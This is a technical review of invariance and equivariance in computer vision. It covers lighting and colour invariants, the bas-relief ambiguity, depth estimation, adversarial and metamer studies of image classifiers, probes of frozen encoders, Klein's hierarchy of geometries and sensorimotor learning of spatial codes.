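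To test how lighting affects image gradients on real objects, researchers photographed 20 objects, including a telephone, folded cloth and plants, under each of 64 flashes mounted on a dome. They took more than 20 million gradient samples from the 1,280 photographs. When they compared the gradients at the same pixel under two different lights, the most common angle between them was zero.

They then used these statistics to recognise faces. The system had one photograph of each of ten people, lit from the front, and had to identify 440 others lit from different directions. It made no mistakes when the light was up to 50 degrees from the camera's line of sight. Between 50 and 77 degrees, its error rate was 1.4%, while comparing brightness directly gave 65%. A method that modelled the shadows on each face made no errors, but it used several training photographs per person. All the faces were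 in the same pose, so the test did not measure how well the system handles combined changes of light and viewpoint.

### The bas-relief ambiguity

The two-image theorem does not apply to a system that sees an object under many lights, but such a system may still be unable to recover the object's depth. Sculptors have long exploited this. *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* (Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, 1999) shows two marble figures that look fully rounded from the front but rise only 5 centimetres from their background.

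If f(x, y) is the height of the surface at each point of the image, they replace it with

λf(x, y) + μx + νy

where λ is greater than zero. A λ below 1 flattens the object and a λ above 1 stretches it, while μ and ν tilt it. They proved that if the albedo and the lights change to match, the new object produces exactly the same images as the old one, under every possible combination of distant lights.

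The proof takes one line. At each point, let b be the surface normal, scaled to have a length equal to the albedo, and let s be an arrow towards the light with a length equal to the light's strength. The Lambertian model then says that brightness is the dot product of b and s. Let G be the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (μ, ν, λ). Changing the surface as above, and its albedo to match, multiplies b by the transposed inverse of G. Multiplying s by G cancels this:

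(G⁻ᵀb) · (Gs) = b · s

Suppose a sculptor halves the relief of a face, so that λ is 0.5 and μ and ν are zero. The table covers a flat part of the face, parallel to the background, and a sloping part that directly faces the light in the original.

| | Full relief | Half relief |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the sloping part | 1 | 0.5 |
| Height of the light above the background | 45° | 27° |
| Strength of the light | 141 | 112 |
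| Albedo of the flat part | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Albedo of the sloping part | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Brightness of the flat part | 30 | 30 |
| Brightness of the sloping part | 42 | 42 |

The shadows also match, whatever the material, because lowering the light exactly compensates for flattening the surface. Matching the shading requires different paint on the flat and sloping parts, which sculptors don't normally apply. Belhumeur and colleagues found that the missing paint hardly matters for moderate changes in depth. When they left the albedo unchanged in computer-generated images of a head, they could not see the difference from the front for λ between 0.5 and 1.5. At a λ of 0.1, the shading can reveal that the surface is flat.

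Turning the head slightly doesn't help either. In an earlier version of the paper, turning a normal head by 5 degrees produced nearly the same image as turning a flattened one by 7 degrees or a stretched one by 3.5, so an observer who doesn't know the exact angle can't tell which head turned. The difference is obvious from the side.

### When the ambiguity disappears

The result assumes that the surface is matte, the lights are far away, light reaches the surface only directly, and the camera sees the object along parallel rays. It also assumes that the observer knows neither the albedo nor the strength of the lights. If the whole object has the same albedo, or all the lights are equally strong, the only remaining ambiguity is whether the surface bulges outwards or inwards, which can be resolved using cast shadows.

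Chandraker, Kahl and Kriegman (2005), in *Reflections on the Generalized Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, dropped the assumption that surfaces receive only direct light. In a hollow, such as the corner of an eye socket, each side reflects some light onto the other. The amount depends on the distance between the sides, which changes when the object is flattened. They proved that for general surfaces with hollows, these reflections remove the ambiguity completely.

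The proof does not cover every shape. A convex object, such as a ball, has no parts that light each other, so there are no reflections to use. Chandraker and colleagues also show that a different ambiguity remains for surfaces with the same cross-section all along their length, like a straight gutter. Because measurements are noisy, they expect similar trouble with surfaces close to this shape.

Light rays converge in a real camera, and this perspective effect also helps resolve the ambiguity. *On the well-posedness of uncalibrated photometric stereo under general lighting* (Brahimi, Quéau and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier proof that the ambiguity vanishes under true perspective when each photograph has a single distant light. It extends the result to an approximate model of more general lighting, including light from many directions at once. The method needs a known focal length and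 several photographs taken from one fixed position.

But removing the ambiguity does not provide a distance in metres. Brahimi and colleagues' equations determine how the logarithm of depth changes from pixel to pixel. Multiplying every depth by ten adds the same constant to every logarithm and leaves these changes the same, so a nearby toy car and a distant real one would give the same answer.

These proofs also describe ideal measurements. People see real objects in perspective, with all their reflections, and still make errors of this kind. Belhumeur and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judging the surfaces of photographed sculptures got the general shape right but consistently misjudged its relief and slant.

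### Normalised colour

One of the simplest practical methods is to divide each pixel's red, green and blue values by their sum. In sunlight, an orange car door might have the values (120, 60, 20), which become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). In the shade, half as much light gives (60, 30, 10), which leads to the same result. In the Lambertian model, the strength of the light and the angle of the surface multiply all three colours equally, so dividing by the sum cancels both.

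This works only if the colour of the light stays the same. If the blue part of the light halves at dusk while the rest does not change, the door's values become (120, 60, 10), or about (0.63, 0.32, 0.05) after normalisation. The method also removes differences that matter. A white van at (200, 200, 200) and a grey road at (80, 80, 80) both become (0.33, 0.33, 0.33).

Darkness also makes small errors in the measured values cause large errors in the normalised colour. If the door is so dark that its values are (6, 3, 1), an error of one unit each in red and green can change them to (5, 4, 1). The normalised colour then changes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

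Zickler, Mallick and colleagues, in *Color Subspaces as Photometric Invariants*, object that normalised colour discards shading, which contains information about shape. Their method keeps the shading and removes only highlights, the bright reflections on glossy surfaces. Highlights usually have the colour of the light. If that colour is known, one can rotate the axes of colour space so that one axis points along it. The values along the other two axes are then free of highlights, so methods that recover shape from matte surfaces can use them. But someone must first measure or estimate the colour of the light.

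### Colour-invariant layers and day-to-night tests

A network can also start with a layer that calculates an invariant, and learn everything else from the result. *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a layer, CIConv, based on a physical model of how materials reflect light. Its most successful version measures how quickly brightness and colour change across the image and divides the result by the local brightness. If an edge separates pixels of 100 and 60, the difference of 40 divided by the average of 80 gives 0.5. With a tenth of the light, the pixels are 10 and 6, and the result is still 0.5. The layer first blurs the image to reduce noise, by an amount learned in training.

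The test used ten kinds of everyday object. The networks trained on 1,000 daytime photographs of each kind and were given night-time photographs only in the test. Some networks also trained with lighting augmentation, which randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colours of the training images.

| Network | Day (%) | Night (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 79.0 | 36.0 |
| ResNet-18 with augmentation | 80.4 | 48.3 |
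| Normalised colour with augmentation | 63.4 | 41.7 |
| CIConv | 79.7 | 53.6 |
| CIConv with augmentation | 81.5 | 59.7 |

Augmentation raised the ordinary network's accuracy at night by 12 points, and adding CIConv raised it by another 11. CIConv alone did better than augmentation alone. Even the best network was 22 points less accurate at night than by day.

Other versions of the layer ignored more kinds of change, such as shading, highlights or the colour of the light, but they did worse at night. They missed edges between greyish surfaces and seemed to amplify the noise in dark areas. Ignoring more of the lighting made the network less reliable because it also removed more information about the object.

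CIConv also improved results on tasks closer to driving. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and its score measures how well the labelled regions overlap with the correct ones. CIConv raised the score of a network trained only on daytime images from 34.1 to 41.6 on one set of night-time street scenes, and from 30.6 to 34.5 on another. The best competing method, which also trained on night-time images, scored 49.4 and 42.5. On a task that involved recognising places in Tokyo by day and night, CIConv raised the score from 85.0 to 88.3.

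The physical model assumes opaque, matte materials and a single, even light. A street at night has glossy cars, windows and many lamps, so it breaks all these assumptions. The layer still helped, which suggests that an approximate correction is better than none.

### Colour-equivariant layers

Some tasks depend on colour, so *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) introduces a layer, CEConv, that tracks changes of colour instead of ignoring them. It applies group convolution to hue, the property that distinguishes red from green or blue. Hues form a circle, so one can rotate them much like an image.

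With three steps of 120 degrees, each hue rotation moves the red value to green, green to blue and blue to red. A filter that responds to red gets two copies, one for green and one for blue. For a pixel with the values (200, 50, 50), the three responses are 200, 50 and 50. If the hue shifts by one step, the pixel becomes (50, 200, 50) and the responses become 50, 200 and 50. The same numbers appear in a new order, so the layer can recognise a shape in any of the three hues and still record which hue it was.

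In a test with coloured digits, the network had to identify both the digit and its colour, for example "red 4", and some combinations were rare among the 1,514 training images. CEConv was right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for an ordinary network. A version that kept only the strongest of the three responses scored 29%, because it could no longer tell the colours apart.

The invariant version does better than the equivariant one when colour is not informative. In a second test, each digit had a typical hue, and the experimenters gradually increased the random variation around it. The invariant version overtook the equivariant one once the standard deviation reached 48 degrees. By then colour was mostly noise, and keeping track of it wasted part of the equivariant network.

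Tests on photographs compared accuracy on the original images with average accuracy over all hue shifts. The equivariant network in the table uses CEConv in the first two of its four stages. Augmentation here means training on images with randomly changed colours.

| Network | Flowers, original (%) | Flowers, shifted (%) | Cars, original (%) | Cars, shifted (%) | ImageNet, original (%) | ImageNet, shifted (%) |
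|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Equivariant | 68.4 | 33.3 | 77.1 | 68.2 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Ordinary with augmentation | 68.8 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Equivariant with augmentation | 71.7 | 71.4 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

Augmentation did more for robustness than the equivariant layers did. With augmentation, equivariance added 3 points on flowers, less than 2 on shifted ImageNet images and nothing on cars. One reason is that CEConv has only three hue steps. Its accuracy on flowers peaked at hue shifts of 0, 120 and -120 degrees and was lower in between.

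The same tests included CIConv and showed that its invariance can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, accuracy on the original images fell from 71.3% to 38.8%. On cars, where paint color is little help in identifying a car's model, it rose from 76.5% to 79.5%.

Nightfall mainly changes brightness, so a hue shift is also a poor way to imitate it. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends equivariance to saturation (how vivid a colour is) and luminance (how bright it is). These are harder to handle than hue because they have a minimum and a maximum. According to *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), earlier designs treated them as positions on an endless line, which caused visible errors. Scale-equivariant networks have the same problem at the ends of their range.

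Yang and colleagues solve this by placing the values on a circle. Each value appears twice, once on the way up from the minimum to the maximum and once on the way back down, so a shift never moves a value out of range. Their network outperformed ordinary networks and earlier equivariant ones on tasks such as telling similar categories apart and classifying medical images. They also show that the method can handle changes of scale.

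### Depth estimation in changing light

The correct distance to a parked car is the same at noon and at midnight, so a depth model's output should be invariant to lighting. *UniLumos* (2025), which presents a system for changing the lighting in images and videos, relies on this invariance. During training, it runs a fixed network on the relit frames to estimate depth and surface direction, and uses the estimates to correct the system. The paper justifies this by describing depth and surface direction as strongly separated from illumination. However, the network's estimates may change with the light even though the scene's actual depth and surface direction do not.

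*DepthDark* (Zeng, 2025) reports that large pretrained depth models become notably less effective in low light, and attributes this mainly to a shortage of night-time images with measured depths. Night-time photographs also contain sensor noise and lamp flare, so darkening daytime photographs would not be enough to fill the gap. Zeng therefore simulates both effects, producing dark images that keep the known depths of the originals. A model adapted with these images achieved the best results to date on two sets of night-time driving scenes.

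A depth model that ignored all effects of lighting would also lose information, because shading depends on the slope of a surface. *ReDepth Anything* (2025) uses shading to improve the output of an existing model, Depth Anything V2, by relighting the scene. In the paper's examples, it removes false bumps from flat areas and adds missing detail. The evaluation scales and shifts the predicted depths to fit the measured ones as closely as possible before scoring each result, so the scores reflect the shape of the scene and not its distance in metres.

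## What an invariant representation throws away

A model that ignores lighting completely cannot use shading to judge the slope of a surface. Every exact invariance causes a similar loss of information, and we can identify what is lost with a short argument.

### The orbit argument

Let f be an encoder that is invariant to a group of transformations, so f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every image x. A readout r receives only the features, so its answer for the transformed image is

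r(f(gx)) = r(f(x))

The readout therefore gives one answer for the whole orbit. If a quantity differs between two images in the same orbit, the readout must be wrong about at least one of them, no matter how large it is or how much training data it has.

Suppose the features are exactly invariant to image size, and the camera faces a life-size cardboard print of a car against a plain background. The print's image is 150 pixels tall at 10 metres and 50 pixels tall at 30 metres. Because the print is flat, moving the camera closer only enlarges its image. Apart from lost detail, the two photographs are therefore in the same orbit and have the same features, so every readout gives the same distance for both. If half the training images show the print at 10 metres and half at 30, predicting 20 metres minimises the average squared error, but this is off by 10 metres for every image.

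Approaching a real car is only approximately the same as enlarging its photograph. Suppose the front bumper and the rear window are equally wide and 4 metres apart. In the image, the bumper is 34/30 ≈ 1.13 times as wide as the window when the bumper is 30 metres away, and 14/10 = 1.4 times as wide when it is 10 metres away. Enlarging a photograph leaves this ratio unchanged, so size-invariant features can keep it. A readout could then calculate the distance as 4/(1.4 − 1) = 10 metres. The method quickly becomes unreliable as the distance increases. At 100 metres the ratio is 1.04, and a 1% error in measuring it changes the answer to about 79 or 135 metres.

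Equivariant features can preserve apparent size. For example, an encoder might output a description of the object's shape along with the base-2 logarithm of its height in pixels. For the cardboard print, the logarithm is 7.2 at 10 metres and 5.6 at 30. A readout that names objects can ignore this number, and one that estimates distance can use it in the pinhole relation.

What a network discards also depends on where in the network the invariance arises. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the early part of a network is invariant, the whole network is too. The reverse does not hold, so a classifier that outputs "car" at every distance may still have features that encode distance.

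### Classifiers that ignore changes of content

Many studies have shown that classifiers are too sensitive to tiny changes that people can't see, which can alter the label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for the opposite fault, where an image's content changes completely and the output stays the same.

They built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, from which one can calculate the image again. The first 1,000 numbers are scores for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the classifier ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores s from one photograph with the unused numbers n from another and ran the network F in reverse:

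x* = F⁻¹(s, n)

The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's ImageNet error rate of 29.5% was normal for its time, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%. A search that adjusted pixels step by step found close matches of the same kind for ResNet-152, a conventional network.

Some different images must produce the same 1,000 scores, because the scores cannot distinguish all the images that about 150,000 pixel values can form. Surprisingly, the images with matching scores included nearly natural pictures of other things. The network also still contained the information missing from the scores. In one test, a second classifier that used only the numbers the original classifier ignored did better than the original.

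Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. To test this, they added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position revealed the label. Their networks made no training errors. When the pixel was missing from the test images, a ResNet got 74% of them wrong and the reversible network 57%. A new loss, which penalised the reversible network whenever a second classifier could read the digit from the ignored numbers, reduced its error rate to 35%.

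### The conflict between stability and sensitivity

One defence against tiny, invisible changes is to train a network to give the same label to every image within a fixed distance of a training image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that this defence makes networks more likely to miss real changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explained this conflict and measured it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

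Let ε be the largest change the defence covers, and let ε* be the smallest change that makes people see a particular 3 as a 5. If ε is larger than ε*, the network must classify that 5 as a 3. If ε is smaller than ε*, the network may still misclassify images changed by more than ε that people would read as a 3. A measure of distance that always ranked images as people do would avoid this conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task.

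The researchers wrote a program that changed each digit to resemble the closest training image of a different digit. In this version, the limit on each pixel's change was either 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from black (0) to white (1). They also edited some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With the limit at 0.4, 37% of the program's 100 edits succeeded, as did 88% of the hand edits.

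The table shows how often three networks' labels matched people's labels for images whose digit had changed. Two of the networks had defences against small changes.

| Network | Unmodified digits (%) | Changes up to 0.3 (%) | Changes up to 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99 | 33 | 51 |
| Trained on worst-case changes up to 0.3 | 99 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 99 | 0 | 8 |

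Another network was mathematically proven to keep its correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on 63% of the program's images but only 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was valid, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images reduced the problem, although networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was then the only vision task on which networks could resist sizeable changes. Their results concern the final label. Other work they cite examined the category scores and found the opposite, with defended networks less likely to give nearly the same scores to images of different things.

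### Images that only a network finds equivalent

In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until one layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph. All later layers then responded to the two images in nearly the same way, so the network gave both the same label.

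People had to sort these images into 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. For all ten standard vision networks, people's accuracy fell as the matched layer got deeper. It was close to guessing for the last layers, whose metamers often looked like noise. Four self-supervised networks gave similar results, so training on labels was not the cause. Training on pictures with altered textures didn't help.

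Training on worst-case changes, the type of defence that made digit readers miss real changes, made the metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than natural photographs. The two findings are compatible because Tramèr and colleagues made limited changes to real digits and checked the final label, while Feather and colleagues matched whole layers and put no limit on pixel changes. Among 25 networks trained this way, those that resisted small changes better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

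Feather and colleagues also found that people struggled most with metamers that other networks failed to recognise, so many of these invariances are specific to one network. Consistent with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several networks at once raised the metamers' recognisability scores. However, metamers from groups of vision transformers with defences against small changes could look natural and still score low.

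A camera on a car will never record most of these noise-like metamers, so they are little help in estimating how often a network will fail on the road. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested properties closer to everyday vision. People notice a change in an object's three-dimensional shape more easily than an equivalent change in a flat pattern, and some neurons in the visual system respond to the relative sizes of an object's parts. Both properties were almost absent from 14 networks trained to name ImageNet objects, but the sensitivity to three-dimensional shape appeared in some networks trained on scenes or faces. Most measurements came from the layer just before the final answer, where information that is useless for naming is most likely to be missing.

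### What frozen encoders still contain

The orbit argument requires exact invariance, which trained networks rarely have. Kvinge and colleagues measured how far networks deviate from it and found that some with random weights were more invariant than trained ones. Training a network for a task that does not depend on pose or distance therefore does not necessarily remove that information from its features.

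Researchers test what information remains with a probe, a small readout trained on a frozen encoder's features. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), El Banani, Raj and colleagues probed ten models. Probes on DINOv2 produced depth maps detailed enough to show a cow's ear, and those on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were a close second. Probes on CLIP produced blurry maps and seemed to rely on rough rules, such as that floor pixels are close.

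The same study found that the models matched points between two photographs accurately when the viewpoints were similar, but very poorly when they were far apart. It also found that a probe predicting depth in metres for single objects captured each object's average distance but none of its relief. El Banani and colleagues therefore rescaled each object's depths to run from 0 to 1, so their scores for objects measure shape and not distance.

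More recent work has made progress on both. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) presents a method whose matching errors stay low even between extreme angles. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found strong three-dimensional information in the features of video generators trained without 3D data, sometimes more than in large models built for 3D tasks. *RePT* (2026) tests probes on depth in metres, without rescaling the predictions to fit the measurements. On scans of indoor scenes, it reports that its encoder gives a modest gain over DINOv2 and VGGT in depth and a larger one in estimating how the camera had moved. The comparison includes a probe that receives the same features for every image, which is a useful check because rooms are similar in size and a fixed guess can be fairly close.

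Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the training and test cameras are in similar places, a probe may find the viewing direction from a few simple cues, such as the length of a shadow. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tested for this with computer-generated scenes of a red and a blue sphere. The centres of the spheres stayed at the same two pixels while the camera moved around them, so their positions in the image did not reveal the viewing direction. Linear probes on eight frozen models estimated this direction, α, first from familiar camera paths and then from positions well outside the training range. For comparison, Ding trained a small network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees.

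| Source of the estimate | Error on familiar paths | Error outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 2.4° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | 2.7° | 8.0° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.9° | 22.3° |
| Measured spheres and shadows | 3.6° | 63.4° |

On familiar paths, the measurements were about as good as the models' features. Outside the training range they failed, while seven of the eight models stayed within about 8 degrees. The features also had a simple equivariant structure. After subtracting the average for each camera path, Ding could approximate the difference between the two spheres' features as

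W (cos α, sin α)

where W is a single matrix for all scenes. As the camera circles the spheres, this part of the features moves around an ellipse. It accounted for 69% of the variation in DINOv2's features in new scenes.

The results were weaker for scans of real household objects. No model had one matrix that worked for every pair of objects. Probes trained on a single pair were accurate to within a few degrees near the training cameras but failed outside their range.

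A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. In PixArt-α, an image generator, removing the two-dimensional pattern at one layer raised the direction error at the next from 7 to 37 degrees, so later layers depended on it. But when Ding set the pattern to a new direction while the model generated an image, the view turned by at most 7 degrees instead of the requested 90 or 180.

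Some information may also be too weak or too hard to extract. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* reports that a small readout did poorly at estimating how far an image had rotated from the features of DINOv2 and a similar encoder, iBOT. Training aimed at equivariance raised iBOT's R² from 0.238 to 0.937, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average.

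### Keeping invariant and equivariant features side by side

An encoder can devote some of its features to what stays the same and others to what changes. Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, do this with a method called SIE. It divides 512 features into two halves, and a separate small network processes each half before the loss compares them. If u and v are the processed halves for one view of an object, and u′ and v′ are those for another, the main part of the loss is

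a‖u − u′‖² + b‖P_g v − v′‖²

The first term rewards invariance. In the second, g is the rotation between the two views and P_g is a matrix that must turn v into v′. The numbers a and b weight these two terms. Further terms stop the encoder from giving every image the same features.

Earlier methods passed g to the predictor as an extra input, but training tended to remove g's influence, which made the features invariant again. SIE instead computes the whole matrix P_g from g, so the predictor's output must depend on the rotation.

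Garrido and colleagues tested the method on 3DIEBench, a set of about 2.5 million computer-generated images of 52,472 objects in 55 classes. The table gives accuracy at naming the objects and R² for estimating the rotation between two views. VICReg is the self-supervised method that SIE builds on.

| Features | Naming accuracy (%) | Rotation R² |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 84.7 | 0.41 |
| SimCLR | 86.7 | 0.50 |
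| SIE, both halves | 82.9 | 0.73 |
| SIE, invariant half | 82.1 | 0.23 |
| SIE, equivariant half | 80.3 | 0.73 |
| Network trained with the correct answers | 87.5 | 0.76 |

SIE estimated rotation almost as well as a network trained directly on the task, but its naming accuracy was 1.8 points lower than VICReg's. Even the invariant half of SIE's representation retained some information about rotation. VICReg and SimCLR retained more than that half did, although their losses encouraged invariance to rotation.

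However, SIE kept only the change its designers had chosen. The colours of the floor and the light also varied between views, but the loss did not train the equivariant half to track them. R² for predicting these colours was 0.07, compared with 0.99 for a network trained to predict them. An encoder split this way for rotation could discard distance just as thoroughly.

*seq-JEPA* (Ghaemi, Muller and Bakhtiari, 2025) obtains both invariant and equivariant features without a separate loss for each. Its model receives several views of an object, along with the rotation from each view to the next, and predicts the features of another view. The features of individual views become equivariant because the prediction depends on the rotation. A transformer combines the views into a summary, which becomes largely invariant.

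With five views at test time, the summary reached 87.4% naming accuracy and an R² of 0.71 for rotation. Under the same training conditions, SIE reached 77.5% and 0.58. Part of the gain in naming came from the extra views, since a single-view version scored 84.1% and 0.65. When the model did not receive the rotations, naming accuracy was still 86.1%, but R² fell to 0.29.

Both methods need a record of how one view differs from the next, which ordinary photo collections don't include. In another experiment, Ghaemi and colleagues get this information from a single photograph by using small patches of it as the views and the shift between patch centres as the change. The model learns about position within the image but not about rotation in depth.

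3DIEBench rotates objects without moving them, so a high score does not show that the features encode an object's position. *EquiCaps* (2025) therefore adds changes of position to the benchmark so that it can test rotation and movement together.

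## Topological and metric invariants compared

An encoder that ignores an object's position, orientation and size can still describe its shape, but "shape" has several meanings. If we allow any amount of stretching, a square picture frame and a car tyre have the same shape, because each is a single piece with one hole. A glazier cutting glass would treat two square frames as different if one were a centimetre wider.

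In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein proposed classifying geometries by their groups of transformations. He defined the subject of each geometry as the properties that every transformation in its group leaves unchanged. A larger group includes more transformations, so it leaves fewer properties unchanged.

### The ladder of geometries

In *The many facets of shape*, Todd and Petrov (2022) describe Klein's hierarchy as a ladder and add topology, which Klein's original proposal left out. Each geometry in the table permits the changes in its own row and the rows below, and preserves the properties in its own row and the rows above. The last column lists what stays true of a square picture frame with 50-centimetre sides after any permitted change.

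| Geometry | Permitted changes | Properties that survive | The frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | Stretching, bending and twisting, without tearing, gluing or making holes | Connectedness, number of holes, inside and outside | One piece with one hole |
| Projective | Changes that keep straight lines straight, as when a camera photographs a flat surface at an angle | Collinearity (whether points lie on one line), cross-ratios | Four straight sides |
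| Affine | Shearing, and stretching by different amounts in different directions | Parallelism, ratios of lengths along parallel lines | Opposite sides parallel |
| Similarity | Uniform resizing | Angles, all ratios of lengths | A square |
| Euclidean | Shifting, turning and mirroring | Lengths and areas | A square with 50 cm sides |

In topology, a square picture frame is equivalent to a tyre. In projective geometry it is not, because no projective transformation bends four straight sides into a circle, but the frame is still equivalent to one with four unequal sides and no right angles. In affine geometry it is equivalent only to parallelograms, and in similarity geometry only to squares. Only Euclidean geometry distinguishes the frame from a smaller copy made for a doll's house.

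Green, in *A Layered View of Shape Perception*, calls one property more stable than another if it survives a wider set of transformations. Less stable properties can imply more stable ones, but not the reverse. Every square is a parallelogram and every parallelogram has four sides, but a four-sided figure need not be either. A program that has all of an object's lengths can therefore work out its angles, parallel edges and holes, but it cannot work out a length from the number of holes.

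The last three rows share a formula. If x lists a point's coordinates, an affine transformation moves the point to

Ax + b

where b is a shift and A is any matrix that has an inverse. For a similarity, A must equal sR, where R is a rotation or reflection and s is a single scale factor. For a Euclidean transformation, s must also equal 1. The whole difference between the last two rows is the number s, and this is the number that separates a nearby toy car from a distant real one.

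Even the Euclidean row doesn't include distance from the camera, which is needed for braking. A car's length stays the same as it drives away but its distance changes, so an encoder could record every length on the car correctly and still discard its distance. Green counts distance and direction from the viewer among the least stable properties, since shifting, turning or resizing an object can all alter them.

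The cross-ratio, which survives perspective, shows how much a photograph can preserve without preserving metres. For four points A, B, C and D on a line, it is

(AC × BD) / (BC × AD)

Suppose a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.2 metres above a flat road, and four marks lie straight ahead at 10, 20, 30 and 60 metres. Under the pinhole model, they appear 120, 60, 40 and 20 pixels below the horizon. The first two gaps are both 10 metres on the road but 60 and 20 pixels in the image, so perspective does not preserve their ratio. The cross-ratio of the four marks is (20 × 40)/(10 × 50) = 1.6 on the road and (80 × 40)/(20 × 100) = 1.6 in the image. It would also be 1.6 if every mark were twice as far away.

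Other visual evidence also only partly determines a solid object's shape. Todd and Petrov cite analyses showing that two successive views of a rotating object determine its shape only up to stretching or shearing along the line of sight. This ambiguity is affine, like the bas-relief ambiguity in shading.

### Two senses of topological invariance

The number of holes in a shape is a topological invariant. Researchers also call a representation of positions "topological" when neighbouring positions have neighbouring representations.

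For example, a parked car might be 150 pixels tall in an image taken from 10 metres away, 75 from 20 metres and 50 from 30. As a code for the camera's position along the street, this height preserves topology, because a small step always changes it slightly and no two positions share a value. It doesn't preserve equal spacing, because the first 10-metre step changes it by 75 pixels and the next by 25. A code equal to the distance, in any unit, would change by the same amount for both steps.

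A system's output can carry topological information without metric information, or the reverse. A program that counts holes outputs 1 for a tyre wherever the camera is, so its output can't be used to work out the camera's position. A car's height in pixels changes with the camera's position, but it can't be used to work out how many holes the car has.

### Learning the structure of space by prediction

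A network trained for another purpose can develop a spatial code. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) trained a network to predict what a moving sensor would record next, then examined how it had encoded the sensor's positions.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that if an object moves a metre away, an observer can restore the original view by moving a metre towards it, but no movement of the observer can undo a change in the object's colour. The same movement works for any object, so the movements that cancel such changes describe space itself and don't depend on what it contains.

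The simulated agent has a fixed base and a sensor that it can move. Its motor state m is the setting of its motors, p is the resulting position of the sensor relative to the base, and s is the sensor's reading. The agent has access to m and s but never to p. The state of its surroundings, ε, determines which reading each motor state produces:

s = φ_ε(m)

The topological invariant concerns two motor states in the same surroundings. In its exact form, it states that they give the same reading if and only if they put the sensor in the same place:

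φ_ε(m) = φ_ε(m′) ⇔ p = p′

Readings vary continuously with position, so nearly equal readings also correspond to nearby positions. An arm with three joints can often reach the same point in several ways, and the readings show that it is the same point.

The metric invariant compares two moves. Suppose m₁ and m₂ give two different readings. The surroundings then shift as a rigid whole from ε to ε′, and the agent finds new motor states, m₁′ and m₂′, that restore those readings. The two moves of the sensor must have been equal:

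φ_ε(m₁) = φ_ε′(m₁′) and φ_ε(m₂) = φ_ε′(m₂′) ⇒ p₂ − p₁ = p₂′ − p₁′

If the surroundings shift by δ, the sensor must also shift by δ to restore a reading, so p₁′ = p₁ + δ and p₂′ = p₂ + δ. Subtracting one from the other cancels δ, so p₂′ − p₁′ = p₂ − p₁. For example, a camera might have a lamp in the centre of its view when it is at 0 centimetres and a door handle when it is at 10. After the room slides by 30 centimetres, the camera must be at 30 and 40 to get the same two views. The step between them is still 10 centimetres, even if the joints have to turn by different angles to make it.

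Both invariants assume that no two positions give the same reading in the same surroundings. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz argue that, in practice, two positions need only give different readings in some of the surroundings the agent meets.

Their network has two parts. An encoder turns a motor state into a code h of three numbers, and it processes the current and the next motor state with the same weights. A predictor takes both codes and the current reading, and outputs a predicted reading s̃ for the next position. Training minimises

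L = average of ‖s̃ − s‖²

where s is the reading the sensor actually gets. Nothing in this loss refers to space. The researchers expected a spatial code to emerge because it would make prediction easier. If two motor states have always produced identical readings, giving them the same code lets the network predict that they will match in new surroundings too.

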